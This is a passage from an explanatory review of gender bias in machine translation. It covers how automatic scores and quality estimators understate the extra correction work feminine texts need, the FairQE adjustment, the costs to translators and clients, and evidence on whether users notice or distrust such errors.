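A negative gap means the output is closer to the masculine version. MuST-SHE and MT-GenEval, the test set from Wikipedia biographies, both allow this comparison. Savoldi and colleagues calculated the gap for the Google Translate output that people corrected in their 2024 experiment. For the ambiguous Spanish sentences, BLEU was 43.5 against the feminine references and 54.6 against the masculine ones. For the unambiguous Italian sentences, where the system translated "she" and "he" versions separately, the scores were 42.9 and 44.9.

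An ordinary BLEU score measures overall quality and doesn't show this gap, so a buyer who relies on it may choose the system that is worse at gender. In the comparison by Piazzolla and colleagues, Google Translate had a higher BLEU score than DeepL for Spanish (46.2 against 44.7) but lower gender accuracy (73.4 against 76.3 per cent).

A quality gap could also arise if systems processed source texts about women less accurately. Murillo and colleagues tested this with FLORES+Gender, which has feminine and masculine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences for translation into Basque. Basque rarely marks gender, so a masculine default would rarely produce a wrong word. The researchers compared the output with human translations using chrF++, which measures overlapping strings of characters and words, and TER, which measures the edits needed to match them.

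Automatic scores differed little between feminine and masculine sentences. GPT-5's chrF++ scores, on a scale of 100, were 0.36 points higher for feminine sentences when translating from Spanish and 0.25 points higher from English. Google Translate's were 0.26 and 0.01 points higher for masculine sentences. Of the 60 comparisons across systems, languages and scores, 5 were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, when chance alone would produce about 3, and feminine sentences scored higher in two of the five. The clearest pattern was that some systems did better with generic masculines such as Spanish *los parisinos* ("Parisians") than with feminine forms such as *las parisinas*, which are much less common as words for people in general.

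These results suggest that the problems with feminine texts arise mostly when the system generates the target language. A woman translating her biography from Spanish into Basque probably gets a translation nearly as good as a man would, while one translating from Basque into Spanish is likely to have much more to correct.

### How a small score gap can hide a lot of work

Suppose a system translates "I am a good friend" as "Soy un buen amigo", and the human reference translations are "Soy un amigo estupendo" for a man and "Soy una amiga estupenda" for a woman. TER counts edits in the same way as HTER, but it compares the output with these independent translations. Matching the masculine reference takes two edits, and matching the feminine one takes three. Each reference has four words, so the TER is 50 for the man and 75 for the woman.

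He has nothing to correct, because *buen amigo* is good Spanish, while she has three words to change. Yet her score is only 50% worse than his, because the scoring counts a harmless difference in wording against both of them, which makes their results look more alike.

The experiment showed the same pattern. For the ambiguous Italian sentences from Wikipedia, TER was 55.1 against the feminine references and 46.8 against the masculine ones, a difference of 18 per cent. When people corrected the output, the feminine HTER was three times the masculine one. In points, the gaps were fairly close, at 8.3 for TER and 11.0 for HTER. Savoldi and colleagues conclude from the percentages that automatic scores are not very sensitive to gender. For TER, at least, much of the contrast arises because the score is already high against the masculine references, so the difference in points is less misleading.

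COMET, a neural network that rates a translation's overall quality, obscures more of the gender gap than BLEU does, although it generally agrees better with human judgements. For the same Italian sentences, it scored 83.0 with the feminine references and 86.5 with the masculine ones. A wrong word ending barely changes the meaning of a sentence, so a score that mostly reflects meaning hardly drops, even though a woman using the translation still has to find and correct the ending.

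### Whether scores predict effort

For each sentence, Savoldi and colleagues compared the gap in an automatic score between the feminine and masculine versions with the gaps in two measures of editing work, HTER and editing time. The table shows the correlations across all the samples.

| Gap in | Correlation with gap in HTER | Correlation with gap in time |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.19 | −0.18 |
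| COMET | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| TER | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| HTER | – | 0.54 |

The minus signs are expected, since a high BLEU or COMET score is good and a high HTER is bad, but the correlations are too weak to predict which sentences will make extra work for a woman. Differences in the BLEU gap account for less than 4 per cent of the variation in the HTER gap. Within individual samples, the correlation between the two reached −0.44 in one and was 0.18, which has the wrong sign, in another.

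One reason automatic scores can miss a gender gap is that they depend on the wording of the references. For example, "I work as a scientist" might have the references "Trabajo como científica" and "Trabajo como científico". If the system produces "Trabajo como investigador", it matches only the first two words of each reference. The BLEU gap is zero, but a woman still has to change *investigador* to *investigadora*.

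Noise in the effort data also weakens the agreement between automatic scores and editing effort. If the person who edited an ambiguous sentence into the feminine was fussier than the one who edited it into the masculine, the HTER gap for that sentence grew for a reason no automatic score could have predicted. HTER and editing time come from the same two editors, so they share this noise, which may partly explain why they agree better with each other than with BLEU.

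A defender of automatic scores can therefore reply that they shouldn't be judged on single sentences. Developers use the scores to compare whole systems, and over hundreds of sentences, differences between editors and chance differences in wording largely cancel out. The totals from the 2024 experiment give this reply some support. The table shows how much worse the feminine versions did in the five samples that professionals edited, including the extra editing time in hours and minutes.

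| Sample | BLEU gap | COMET gap | HTER gap | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, unambiguous Wikipedia | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0:47 |
| Italian, TED talks | 6.4 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 1:06 |
| Italian, ambiguous Wikipedia | 9.2 | 3.5 | 11.0 | 1:41 |
| Spanish, ambiguous Wikipedia | 11.0 | 2.9 | 9.1 | 0:59 |
| German, ambiguous Wikipedia | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.1 | 1:42 |

Across these samples, the BLEU gap correlates with the HTER gap at about 0.87. The COMET gap correlates with the HTER gap at about 0.90, although COMET did worst on single sentences. The BLEU gap correlates more weakly with the time gap, at about 0.61. Spanish, for example, has the largest BLEU gap but only the fourth-largest time gap.

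However, there are only five data points, all from Google Translate. The samples differ mainly in language, how many gendered words they contain and whether the English gives a cue to gender. Almost any score would show a bigger gap where a masculine default makes more words wrong. These results therefore don't show that a score can predict which of two systems would leave women with less work on the same text, which is what a developer or buyer needs to know.

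To settle the matter, researchers would have to repeat the post-editing experiment with one set of sentences and many systems, perhaps ten. Some of the systems would need to have similar overall quality but very different masculine defaults. Otherwise, differences in overall quality could explain both the scores and the editing effort. People would correct every system's output into the feminine and the masculine, and researchers would rank the systems by the gap in editing time and by each automatic score. If the rankings agreed, developers could use the scores to choose between systems, even though the scores are a poor guide to the effort a single sentence takes. If they didn't, a developer could reduce the gender gap in published scores without reducing the work women have to do.

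The paid translators in the 2024 experiment cost €50 each before tax, including the agency's fee, and 14 were enough for one sample of 250 short sentences. Testing ten systems this way would therefore cost about €7,000 for one language.

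## Quality-checking models that prefer masculine translations

BLEU, TER and COMET compare a system's output with a human translation, which most texts that need translating don't have. In quality estimation (QE), a model called an estimator predicts how good a machine translation is using only the source and the translation itself. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes Google's MetricX, for example, as a regression model trained on translation evaluation data to output a quality score. General language models can also act as estimators if prompted for a score from 0 to 100.

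If an estimator rates "Soy un buen amigo" above "Soy una buena amiga", its scores can affect which translation a woman gets when she types "I am a good friend", even though she never sees them.

### Where developers use the scores

Quality-checking models are used to choose training data. In January 2026, Google released TranslateGemma, a set of open translation models. To make training examples for it, the Google Translate Research Team had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate each selected text 128 times and used MetricX to pick the best results (*TranslateGemma Technical Report*, 2026). The team had also used MetricX to help select the texts, and it later used the MetricX score as one of five rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model learns to produce output that scores well.

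A system can also generate several finished translations, score them with an estimator, and show the user the highest-scoring one. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant of this used in the team's entry to WMT, a yearly MT competition. Language models compared the candidates in pairs and voted for the best.

A score can also determine whether a person checks a translation before anyone uses it. WMT (2026) added a task in which programs label each translation as error-free or not, to find text that can be published "without further human intervention".

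### Two ways an estimator can be biased

Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Watching the Watchers*, first posted in 2024, call an estimator biased if it systematically does either of two things. It may give one gender higher scores when the source doesn't specify gender, or it may fail to recognise the right gender more often for one group when the source does specify it. They use a separate measure for each:

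score ratio = score of the feminine translation / score of the masculine translation

Φ = error rate for sources about women / error rate for sources about men

Both should be 1. For Φ, an error means that the estimator scored the wrong gender at least as high as the right one. A Φ of 2 means twice as many errors about women as about men.

The researchers tested eleven estimators on translations from English into Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Seven were specialised models from the CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX families, and four were general language models. Most of the sentences came from MT-GenEval, the Wikipedia test set. The estimators scored pairs of reference translations that differed only in their gendered words, so any difference in score had to come from those words.

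### When the source doesn't specify gender

Most of the estimators scored the masculine version significantly higher in most languages, though the average difference was often small. *FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests, in which CometKiwi 22 had score ratios between 0.978 in French and 0.994 in German. The larger CometKiwi 23 XL was further from parity, at 0.903 in French. Zaranis and colleagues also found that the preference for masculine forms grew with model size, both within the CometKiwi family and among the three openly available language models.

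The smallest of those language models, Mistral 7B, looked almost perfectly fair, with a ratio of 0.996. But it often gave both versions the same score even when the source made clear that one was wrong. An estimator whose scores barely change with word endings will pass the first test, but it won't help a woman whose translation has the wrong endings.

Most estimators also scored gender-neutral translations below gendered ones, although the English source did not specify gender. This evidence is a little weaker, because making a sentence neutral can mean rewording it, which may itself lower the score. Still, a developer who relies on these scores has little reason to produce the translations that many non-binary people need.

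### When the source does specify gender

In some tests, the gender cue was in the sentence itself, as in "In her thirties, Tymoshenko has worked as a practicing economist and academic", and in others it was in the preceding sentence. The table shows the total error rate and Φ for each estimator, averaged over the eight languages. The last two columns show the results when the researchers also translated the preceding sentence, which they did only for the specialised models.

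| Estimator | Cue in sentence: errors (%) | Φ | Cue in sentence before: errors (%) | Φ | Sentence before translated: errors (%) | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 11 | 1.70 | 28 | 0.84 | 19 | 6.68 |
| CometKiwi 23 XL | 9 | 1.18 | 28 | 0.92 | 17 | 5.09 |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7 | 0.87 | 14 | 2.20 | 14 | 4.85 |
| xCOMET XL | 10 | 1.81 | 29 | 4.53 | 24 | 7.03 |
| xCOMET XXL | 8 | 1.32 | 20 | 4.97 | 20 | 5.47 |
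| MetricX 23 L | 31 | 1.25 | 39 | 0.73 | 34 | 1.53 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12 | 1.19 | 22 | 1.54 | 28 | 1.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31 | 1.16 | 61 | 2.20 | – | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28 | 1.36 | 57 | 2.71 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 74 | 1.13 | 88 | 1.22 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 1.15 | 44 | 2.64 | – | – |

With the cue in the same sentence, ten of the eleven estimators made more errors about women. The exception, CometKiwi 23 XXL, made the fewest errors overall but was still significantly worse for women in two of the eight languages. When the researchers replaced the human translations with correctly gendered output from Google Translate, its Φ rose to 1.62. Because this estimator makes so few errors, a few more can change its Φ considerably, so neither value is strong evidence of how fair it is.

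The language models did much worse when the cue was in the previous sentence, mostly because they often gave the right and wrong versions the same score. GPT-4o did this 38 per cent of the time, which accounts for most of its 44 per cent error rate. Its error rate was still much higher for women (61 per cent) than for men (24 per cent).

### Why translating the context widened the gap

The specialised estimators take one source sentence and one translation. To give them context, the researchers put the preceding English sentence in front of both, so the "translation" began in English and continued in, say, Spanish. In a second version, they used Meta's NLLB model to translate the preceding sentence before adding it to the translation.

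This lowered the total error rate for four of the seven specialised estimators, left it unchanged for two and raised it for MetricX 23 XL. Φ rose for all seven. The improvement was mainly for men. CometKiwi 22's error rate, for example, fell from 32 to 10 per cent for men but rose from 25 to 28 per cent for women.

Those last two rates differ by a factor of 2.8, but the Φ in the table is 6.68 because it averages the ratios from the eight languages, which ranged from 0.8 in Arabic to 10.8 in Russian. Languages with very few errors about men raise that average, so the separate error rates better show the size of the gap.

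Zaranis and colleagues suspect that the translated sentence pushes estimators towards the masculine. That could happen if NLLB used masculine forms for a woman or lost the gender cue. For example, "She joined the university in 1990" can become "Se incorporó a la universidad en 1990", which doesn't show her gender, although the English half of the input still does. Translating the sentence with Google Translate instead of NLLB gave similar results.

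The half-English text may instead have disrupted the estimators' usual preference for masculine forms, which a clean translation then restored. This preference gives the right answer whenever the person is a man, so total errors can fall without any improvement for women. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a developer who chose the version with the lowest total error rate would often have chosen the one with the larger gender gap.

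### From filtered training data to extra corrections

To see how a biased estimator affects training data, the researchers applied a typical quality threshold of 0.8 to CometKiwi 23 XXL's scores for ambiguous English–Italian sentences. The filter kept 75 per cent of the masculine translations and 63 per cent of the feminine ones, although professional translators had written both.

They didn't train a translation system on the filtered data, so the effect on users has to be inferred. If the training data contained *amigo* in 67 per cent of the relevant sentences and *amiga* in 33 per cent, filtering at these rates would raise the masculine share to about 71 per cent. A system that always picks the more likely form would choose *amigo* with or without filtering, so the woman with the biography would have the same three words to correct.

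The filter could do more damage where the two forms are nearly balanced. If a job title were feminine in 54 per cent of the examples, the same filter would leave the masculine form with a slight majority, and the system might switch from always using the feminine to always using the masculine. Every woman in that job would then have to correct a title that was previously right. Losing feminine examples could also make it harder for a system to learn to use the feminine form when "she" clearly refers to the person.

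The same reasoning applies to TranslateGemma, but with less confidence. MetricX was generally the closest to parity in the tests by Zaranis and colleagues. Jang and colleagues tested the XL version of MetricX 24, a smaller relative of the estimator that Google used as a reward, and its score ratios ranged from 0.970 in French to 0.999 in Hindi. When two translations differ only in gender, however, the one with the higher score wins, whether it is ahead by 10 per cent or by a tenth of a per cent.

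### Choosing among candidates

Real candidate translations usually differ in more than their gendered words, so researchers have to measure how much an estimator's preference affects the final choice. Zaranis and colleagues had TowerInstruct, a translation model also used in Manna and colleagues' tests, produce 50 candidates for each ambiguous sentence in six languages. They then selected the candidate that CometKiwi 22 or CometKiwi 23 XXL scored highest. For comparison, they also took TowerInstruct's ordinary output, which uses the most likely word at each step.

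They counted how often the output matched the gendered words in the feminine and masculine references, then subtracted the masculine matches from the feminine ones, so a score of 0 would mean an even balance. The ordinary output scored −45.7. Using CometKiwi 22 to select translations gave a slightly more masculine score of −46.8, while using CometKiwi 23 XXL gave a slightly less masculine −43.5. Both estimators slightly improved overall quality, as measured by COMET.

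Choosing candidates this way increased gender bias with only one of the two estimators, CometKiwi 22, and by about one point, although the researchers write in their introduction that the method amplifies bias. They attribute the increase to CometKiwi 22's bias, but CometKiwi 23 XXL preferred masculine forms more strongly in their tests of ambiguous sentences, so an estimator's score ratio didn't predict its effect on the output. Perhaps CometKiwi 23 XXL is more sensitive to all differences between candidates, so that gender has relatively little effect when the wording varies.

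The comparison may also make both estimators look less harmful than they are. Random sampling tends to produce more feminine forms than always choosing the most likely word, so the 50 candidates probably included feminine versions that the ordinary output lacked. If picking one of the 50 at random would have scored, say, −35, both estimators were discarding feminine candidates. The researchers didn't report a random-choice baseline.

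The measured changes are too small to add or remove much work for users. The larger loss may be that a system that already has *amiga* among its candidates does not offer it to the woman who needs it.

Automatic rankings may not reveal the problem. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that such rankings may be biased towards systems that use QE to choose their output. A system could do well partly because the model that grades it shares the preferences of the model that chose its translations.

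### Deciding what a person checks

None of these studies measured how biased estimators affect human checking, but the filtering result suggests that a translation agency using the same estimator and threshold to decide which sentences to send to a reviser would send 37 of every 100 feminine translations and 25 of every 100 masculine ones. The reviser would spend more time on feminine texts that were already correct, and clients who needed feminine texts might wait longer or pay more.

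Wrongly masculine translations could also pass the quality check. If the source uses "she" and the estimator scores the masculine translation highly, the reviser never sees it. If the user notices the error, correcting it adds to the extra work that Savoldi and colleagues measured.

Even a perfect estimator would let some wrongly masculine translations through. WMT counts a text as error-free if it reads fluently, is factually consistent with the source and needs no linguistic corrections. "Soy un buen amigo" meets that standard even when a woman typed the English, because the estimator has no information about who the user is.

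### An attempt to correct the scores

In April 2026, Jang and colleagues published FairQE, which adjusts the scores of an existing estimator. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini for most of the work and has four steps:

1. The language model looks for words that show a person's gender or leave it open.
2. It rewrites the translation with other genders, changing only the gendered words.
3. The existing estimator scores all the versions, and the language model gives the original translation a score of its own, with instructions to ignore gender unless the source specifies it.
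4. FairQE combines the two scores, giving the language model more weight when the estimator seems more biased.

For an ambiguous sentence, the bias *b* is the difference between the estimator's highest and lowest scores for the different versions. With the settings in the study, the language model's weight is

*w* = 5*b* / (1 + 5*b*).

Suppose the estimator gives *amigo* 0.80 and *amiga* 0.76, and the language model gives both 0.90. Then *b* is 0.04 and *w* is one-sixth. The final scores are about 0.817 and 0.783, so the gap shrinks from 0.040 to 0.033. The formula always leaves some weight on the original estimator, so it can narrow a gap like this one but not close it.

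FairQE raised CometKiwi 22's average score ratio across six languages from 0.985 to 0.994, closing a little over half of the gap to parity. It raised CometKiwi 23 XL's average from 0.955 to 0.980, but moved the German ratio from 0.991 to 1.022. Jang and colleagues call this a slight overcorrection, though the German ratio ended up more than twice as far from parity as before, now in favour of feminine forms.

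When the source specified gender, FairQE's largest improvement over CometKiwi 22 was in Hindi, where the share of correct choices rose from 55.3 to 74.0 per cent. Neutral translations still scored below gendered ones in every language tested.

Some of FairQE's failures come from its first step, detecting gender cues. When a sentence about "all those adventurers" was translated into Spanish, the language model detected a gender cue if the translation used the feminine *aventureras* but not if it used *aventureros*, which can also mean a mixed group. FairQE therefore raised only the feminine score, from 0.747 to 0.842, and left the masculine one at 0.761.

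The adjustment didn't make the estimators less accurate overall. On English–German translations that people had rated, FairQE raised CometKiwi 22's average agreement with those ratings from 0.743 to 0.812, where 1 would be perfect. GPT-4.1-mini did better without FairQE, at 0.830, when the researchers just asked it to list and grade the errors. Switching from that method to FairQE therefore loses some accuracy but narrows the gender gap. The gain over CometKiwi 22 may also come more from the language model's general ability to judge translations than from the treatment of gender.

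Jang and colleagues didn't test gender cues in a preceding sentence, where Zaranis and colleagues had found the largest gaps. They also didn't use FairQE to filter training data or choose between candidate translations, so its effect on the translations people receive is unknown.

FairQE costs about $0.095 per 100 translations. At that price, scoring 128 candidates for each of 10,000 training texts, roughly the scale of TranslateGemma's data for one language pair, would cost about $1,200. For a free translation service, scoring 50 candidates for each sentence a user typed would cost nearly five cents per sentence.

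## Who pays for the corrections, and when benefits are lost

A woman who corrects her own biography spends her own time undoing the masculine default. If a professional translator corrects it, either the client pays for the extra work or the translator does it unpaid. Savoldi and colleagues used the results of their 2024 experiment to estimate the cost of both kinds of correction in euros.

### Two ways to charge for the same job

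The calculation uses the three English–Italian samples that professionals edited, which averaged 5,629 English words. The researchers took €0.09 per source word as the full price of a translation. Post-editing costs a fraction of that, because the translator starts from a machine translation.

Some companies base the fraction on how much editing the draft turned out to need. In the price list the researchers used, clients pay 35 per cent of the full price for an HTER of up to 10, and 40 per cent for an HTER between 10 and 20. The feminine versions had an average HTER of 10.92 and the masculine ones 4.60, so the prices are

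feminine: 5,629 words × €0.09 × 40% ≈ €202.63

masculine: 5,629 words × €0.09 × 35% ≈ €177.30

The client pays €25.33, or 14 per cent, more for the feminine version.

Other companies agree on a flat price per source word before the work starts. At 35 per cent, which the researchers consider realistic for general texts like these, the feminine and masculine versions both cost the client €177.30, so the translator makes the additional corrections without pay. Savoldi and colleagues knew of no flat rate that accounts for gendered words.

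The sums are small for one person, since a 200-word biography would cost €7.20 in the higher bracket and €6.30 in the lower one. The difference matters more to a publisher with thousands of pages about women, or to a translator who works on such texts every day.

### How much depends on one threshold

The feminine average of 10.92 is barely above the threshold of 10, and only one of the three samples exceeds that threshold. The table shows a separate price for each sample, using word counts estimated from the average sentence lengths. "F" stands for feminine and "M" for masculine.

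| Sample | Words | HTER, F | HTER, M | Price, F | Price, M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous Wikipedia | 6,000 | 8.17 | 5.16 | €189 | €189 |
| TED talks | 6,250 | 8.07 | 3.16 | €197 | €197 |
| Ambiguous Wikipedia | 4,250 | 16.51 | 5.47 | €153 | €134 |

With this pricing, the feminine versions cost about €19 more in total, an increase of less than 4 per cent instead of 14. The whole difference comes from the ambiguous Wikipedia sentences, which contain many job titles. In the other two samples, the feminine versions also took more work but the client pays nothing extra, so the translator does the extra work unpaid even under a system meant to reward effort.

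Separate prices are probably more realistic, since a company would normally treat a biography and a talk as different jobs. But individual jobs vary around these averages, and the feminine versions of some talks would cross the threshold. The result for ambiguous biographies is fairly reliable, because their feminine versions in Spanish and German had an HTER of about 15, well inside the higher bracket.

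Price brackets can also exaggerate a gap. The steps in this price list get steeper, with clients paying 50 per cent of the full price above an HTER of 20, 70 per cent above 25, 90 per cent above 30 and the full price above 40. Suppose a system translated so poorly into some language that even the masculine version had an HTER of 19. If the feminine version were again 6.3 points higher, at 25.3, 5,629 words would cost €203 for the masculine version and €355 for the feminine. The same gap in editing would then cost the client €152 instead of €25. Nobody knows whether the gap would stay the same in a language with poor MT, but if it did, women who need translations into that language could pay much more.

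Savoldi and colleagues compared the price list with the confidential lists of other large translation companies and found it similar but with fewer brackets. If it had another step at an HTER of 5, the feminine TED sentences would cost more than the masculine ones, but the two versions of the unambiguous sentences would still cost the same. The prices are also from 2022 and 2023. The calculation is therefore better evidence that someone has to pay for the corrections than of how much they have to pay.

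### What the translator earns per hour

Savoldi and colleagues write that HTER-based pay compensates translators for the additional effort, but their timings suggest that it does so only in part. The professionals spent an average of 163 minutes on a feminine sample and 92 on a masculine one. At the prices above, HTER-based pay comes to about €75 an hour for feminine texts and €116 for masculine ones. With the flat rate, feminine texts bring in only €65 an hour.

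These hourly figures are too high, because the recorded times leave out the reading of unchanged sentences. With an invented ten seconds added for each of them, the rates are:

| Text and method of payment | Price | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine, either method | €177 | €87 |
| Feminine, by HTER | €203 | €71 |
| Feminine, flat rate | €177 | €62 |

The translator would have to charge about €249 for the feminine version to earn €87 an hour. Under HTER-based pay, the client pays €25 more and the translator still earns less per hour, so they share the extra cost. Under hourly pay, the client would pay all of it.

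A flat rate might spread the cost more widely than the researchers' calculation implies. If translators set their rate to cover an average job, clients with masculine texts slightly overpay for the work involved and clients with feminine texts slightly underpay. This only helps translators with a mix of jobs and enough bargaining power to set their own rates. Someone who translates mostly for a women's magazine would earn less for their time on nearly every job than a colleague at a men's magazine.

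### Paying by the edit

Some companies pay freelance post-editors according to edit distance, the number of characters they change. Silvia Terribile, a translation researcher at the University of Manchester, argues in an article for the Chartered Institute of Linguists that this is unfair, and warns that it may encourage translators to change more than they need to. She analysed 90 million words that 879 translators had translated or post-edited for one company over two and a half years, and found that edit distance didn't correlate strongly with how fast they worked.

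Counting characters especially understates the work of gender corrections. To turn "Soy un buen amigo" into "Soy una buena amiga", a translator has to find and correct three words, adding two letters and replacing one. These edits amount to about 16 per cent of the corrected sentence's 19 characters, including spaces. HTER, which counts words, puts the figure at 75 per cent.

Translators have other complaints about post-editing rates. Toledo-Báez and García-Serrano (2025), in *Sesgos invisibles* ("invisible biases"), collected comments from 29 of them after an experiment. One said that post-editing shouldn't make a translation much cheaper, because the translator still has to check everything. Another said that some texts take more work to post-edit than to translate from scratch, which drives rates down. A third reported that big agencies often tell post-editors to correct only errors and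 leave style alone, partly to keep the price low. A masculine title for a woman is an error even under those instructions, but replacing *expertos*, the masculine plural for "experts", with the neutral *especialistas* might be a change the agency doesn't want.

Savoldi and colleagues suspect that translators who aren't paid for extra corrections may make fewer than a feminine text needs, but they left this for later research. If so, the woman in the text would also be worse off, because she would get a worse translation for the same price.

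### From extra work to lost benefit

Savoldi and colleagues didn't explain in their 2021 survey how such gaps would keep some groups from fully benefiting from language technology. A plausible chain has five steps:

1. Feminine texts take more work to correct.
2. People leave some of the masculine forms in, because they don't notice them or don't have time.
3. The errors end up in documents that matter, such as job applications.
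4. Women trust MT less.
5. They use it less, or stop using it.

The 2024 experiment provides good evidence of the extra work, at least with Google Translate. This work is enough to reduce the benefit women get from machine translation, even if they correct every error and never consider giving it up.

A rough calculation suggests that a feminine text loses between a third and a half of the time that MT would otherwise save. In planning their experiment, Savoldi and colleagues assumed a post-editing speed of 25 words a minute, based on industry standards. At that speed, 5,629 words take 225 minutes. Terribile found post-editing to be 66 per cent faster than human translation on average, so translating the same text from scratch would take about 374 minutes, and MT saves 149 of them. In the English–Italian samples, the feminine versions took 71 minutes longer than the masculine ones, or 49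 with reading time included. Adding those minutes to the 225 reduces the 149-minute saving by the same amount.

The estimate combines two very different data sets. Terribile's translators aimed for the highest possible quality, while those in the experiment made only essential changes, and every sentence in the experiment had at least one gendered word. The benefit of post-editing also varies widely. In Terribile's data, it made translators 130 per cent faster from English into French and 7 per cent slower from English into Swedish. From English into Polish, post-editing was 18 per cent faster on average, but in 89 per cent of the tasks it was on average 4 per cent slower than translating from scratch. Where MT saves so little time, a text that needs many gender corrections may be quicker to translate from scratch.

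The later steps have less support, and two of them conflict. A woman who notices the masculine forms may become annoyed and stop using the MT tool, but her documents will be correct. If she doesn't notice them, they can't reduce her trust in the tool, and she may send out a biography that describes her as a man.

### Errors that people miss

The museum study in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* tested which errors ordinary people notice. At Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. They read four short messages in Spanish, each with an English translation, and chose which of two pictures matched the message. They also rated each translation and said how confident they were. Only the second and third translations contained errors.

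Each visitor saw one of three kinds of error. Some saw awkward English, such as "a bristle instrument" for a stringed instrument. Others saw a fluent mistranslation that pointed to the wrong picture, and the rest saw a fluent mistranslation that didn't. In one misleading example, a Spanish sentence saying that the woman had stepped on letters and signs in many languages became "Write letters and signs of many languages", which led visitors towards a picture of a wall of sticky notes instead of a decorated floor.

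Only the 36 visitors who knew Spanish well could detect every kind of error. The 353 with some Spanish noticed awkward English but not wrong meanings. The 63 with no Spanish didn't reliably notice the awkward English, although native English speakers had spotted it when the researchers were preparing the test. Misleading translations led visitors with little or no Spanish to choose the wrong picture more often, but had no such effect on those who knew Spanish well.

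"Soy un buen amigo" resembles the fluent but wrong translations in the study, which most visitors missed. But none of the study's errors concerned gender, so we can't tell from it how many women would miss this one. The visitors were also reading English, which nearly all of them knew well. A woman translating her biography into Spanish has to judge the Spanish, which should make most errors harder to find. Gender endings could be an exception, because beginners learn that *-o* is usually masculine and *-a* feminine.

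*Translation in the Hands of Many*, a position paper on the public's use of MT, argues that people who don't know one of the two languages are more vulnerable to errors and may trust a translation because it sounds believable. The paper draws on earlier research and reports no new data. It also notes that studies involving ordinary users remain rare, which is one reason the evidence on this question is indirect.

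### When professionals miss them too

Professional translators can also leave masculine forms in. Toledo-Báez and García-Serrano ran an experiment as part of the University of Málaga's NEUROTRAD project. Between December 2022 and April 2023, 36 professionals edited Spanish translations of three news items from the European Medicines Agency, though technical problems meant that only 29 produced usable results. The translations were either raw DeepL output, DeepL output that a professional had already edited, or human translations, and the participants didn't know which was which. They had to make the texts good enough to publish, with no time limit and free use of the internet.

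One item mentioned Emer Cooke, the agency's executive director, who is a woman. DeepL translated her titles as *presidente* and *director ejecutivo*, and three participants left the masculine forms unchanged.

Toledo-Báez and García-Serrano put this at 30 per cent, but three out of 29 is 10 per cent. The higher figure would make sense if about ten participants had received the DeepL version of this text. The paper's other percentages fit that reading. It describes the participants as 70 per cent women, 20 per cent men and 10 per cent non-binary, which gives whole numbers for ten people but not for 29. With a group of ten, the true rate could be from about 7 to 65 per cent.

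The researchers link the errors to a lack of training in post-editing. One of the three was still a student, another had translated for a year as a sideline, and the third had three years of professional experience. Two had taught themselves post-editing. Three cases are too few to show that training makes a difference, though it probably does.

None of the 29 participants changed DeepL's *expertos*. The word can refer to a mixed group, so this isn't the same kind of error. Guides to inclusive language recommend *especialistas* instead, but a translator might know this and still prefer the traditional form.

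In the 2024 experiment, the editors knew in advance which gender each text needed, and even high-school students changed 242 of the 250 sentences that needed feminine forms. The NEUROTRAD participants, by contrast, first had to realise that Emer is an Irish woman's name, or look her up. Finding the errors may therefore depend less on skill than on knowing to look for them. A woman who translates her own biography knows her gender but may not know that the system tends to get it wrong.

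### Where the errors end up

The NEUROTRAD results suggest that misgendering can end up in official news, since people asked to edit the text to a publishable standard left some masculine titles in place. But none of these studies tracked what happened once a misgendered document reached readers, so the consequences are mostly inferred.

Shelby and colleagues use job application videos as an example of how technology that works badly for some people can stigmatise them and lead to further losses. A machine-translated CV could have a similar effect. An employer who reads masculine forms next to a woman's name or photograph might think she was careless or didn't know the language. The error might also help her for a while if the employer prefers men and mistakes her for one. Researchers could test this by sending employers applications that differ only in whether the gender endings are correct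 and comparing the number of replies, as they do in studies of hiring discrimination.

### Whether errors reduce trust

In the museum study, visitors also rated their willingness to use the translation tool again from 1 to 5. The average was 2.81 for those who had seen awkward English, 2.90 for those who had seen misleading translations, and 3.00 for those who had seen wrong meanings that didn't affect their choice of picture. The first two averages were significantly lower than the third, though the differences are small. Every group saw errors, so the study can't show how much less people trust a tool that makes errors than one that makes none.

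If a woman never learns that a fluent Spanish translation used a masculine ending for her, the error is probably most like the harmless wrong meanings, which damaged trust the least. If she finds out after sending the document, it is more like the misleading translations. The museum visitors learned of their mistakes immediately, because the program told them after each message whether they had picked the right picture. Users of ordinary MT seldom get such feedback.

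Feedback had a similar effect in *Ouvia*, the 2026 study of speech translation. In it, 174 English speakers who didn't know Portuguese recorded requests, such as booking a taxi or describing symptoms to a pharmacist, and one of four systems translated them into Portuguese. The speakers rated their satisfaction with the translation, their trust in it and whether they would use it in real life. After learning how well a Portuguese reader had understood the message and how a bilingual person had rated it, they gave new ratings. Average ratings fell by about 0.2 points out of 5 among both white and Black Americans, and by 0.4 among Hindi speakers.

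This is the closest thing to direct evidence on women as users, and it doesn't show a general gap between women and men. Among white Americans, women's estimated ratings were slightly higher than men's. Among Hindi speakers, women's ratings were about 0.2 points lower than men's, a difference that fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The bilingual judges had scored the Hindi-speaking women's translations higher than the men's, so trust evidently depends on more than translation quality.

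The study didn't measure gender errors. The questions for the Portuguese readers were about key information, such as names and quantities, so a woman's request could pass even with masculine forms throughout. Her rating would then not show how she would have reacted to them.

Women might also trust language technology less for reasons unrelated to grammar. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), a study of language models, men reported more trust than other participants, especially in the models' performance. Women pointed out emotional and traditional portrayals of women. The study wasn't about translation, but it suggests that lower trust among women who use MT wouldn't by itself show that masculine defaults were the cause.

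### What speech recognition can and cannot show

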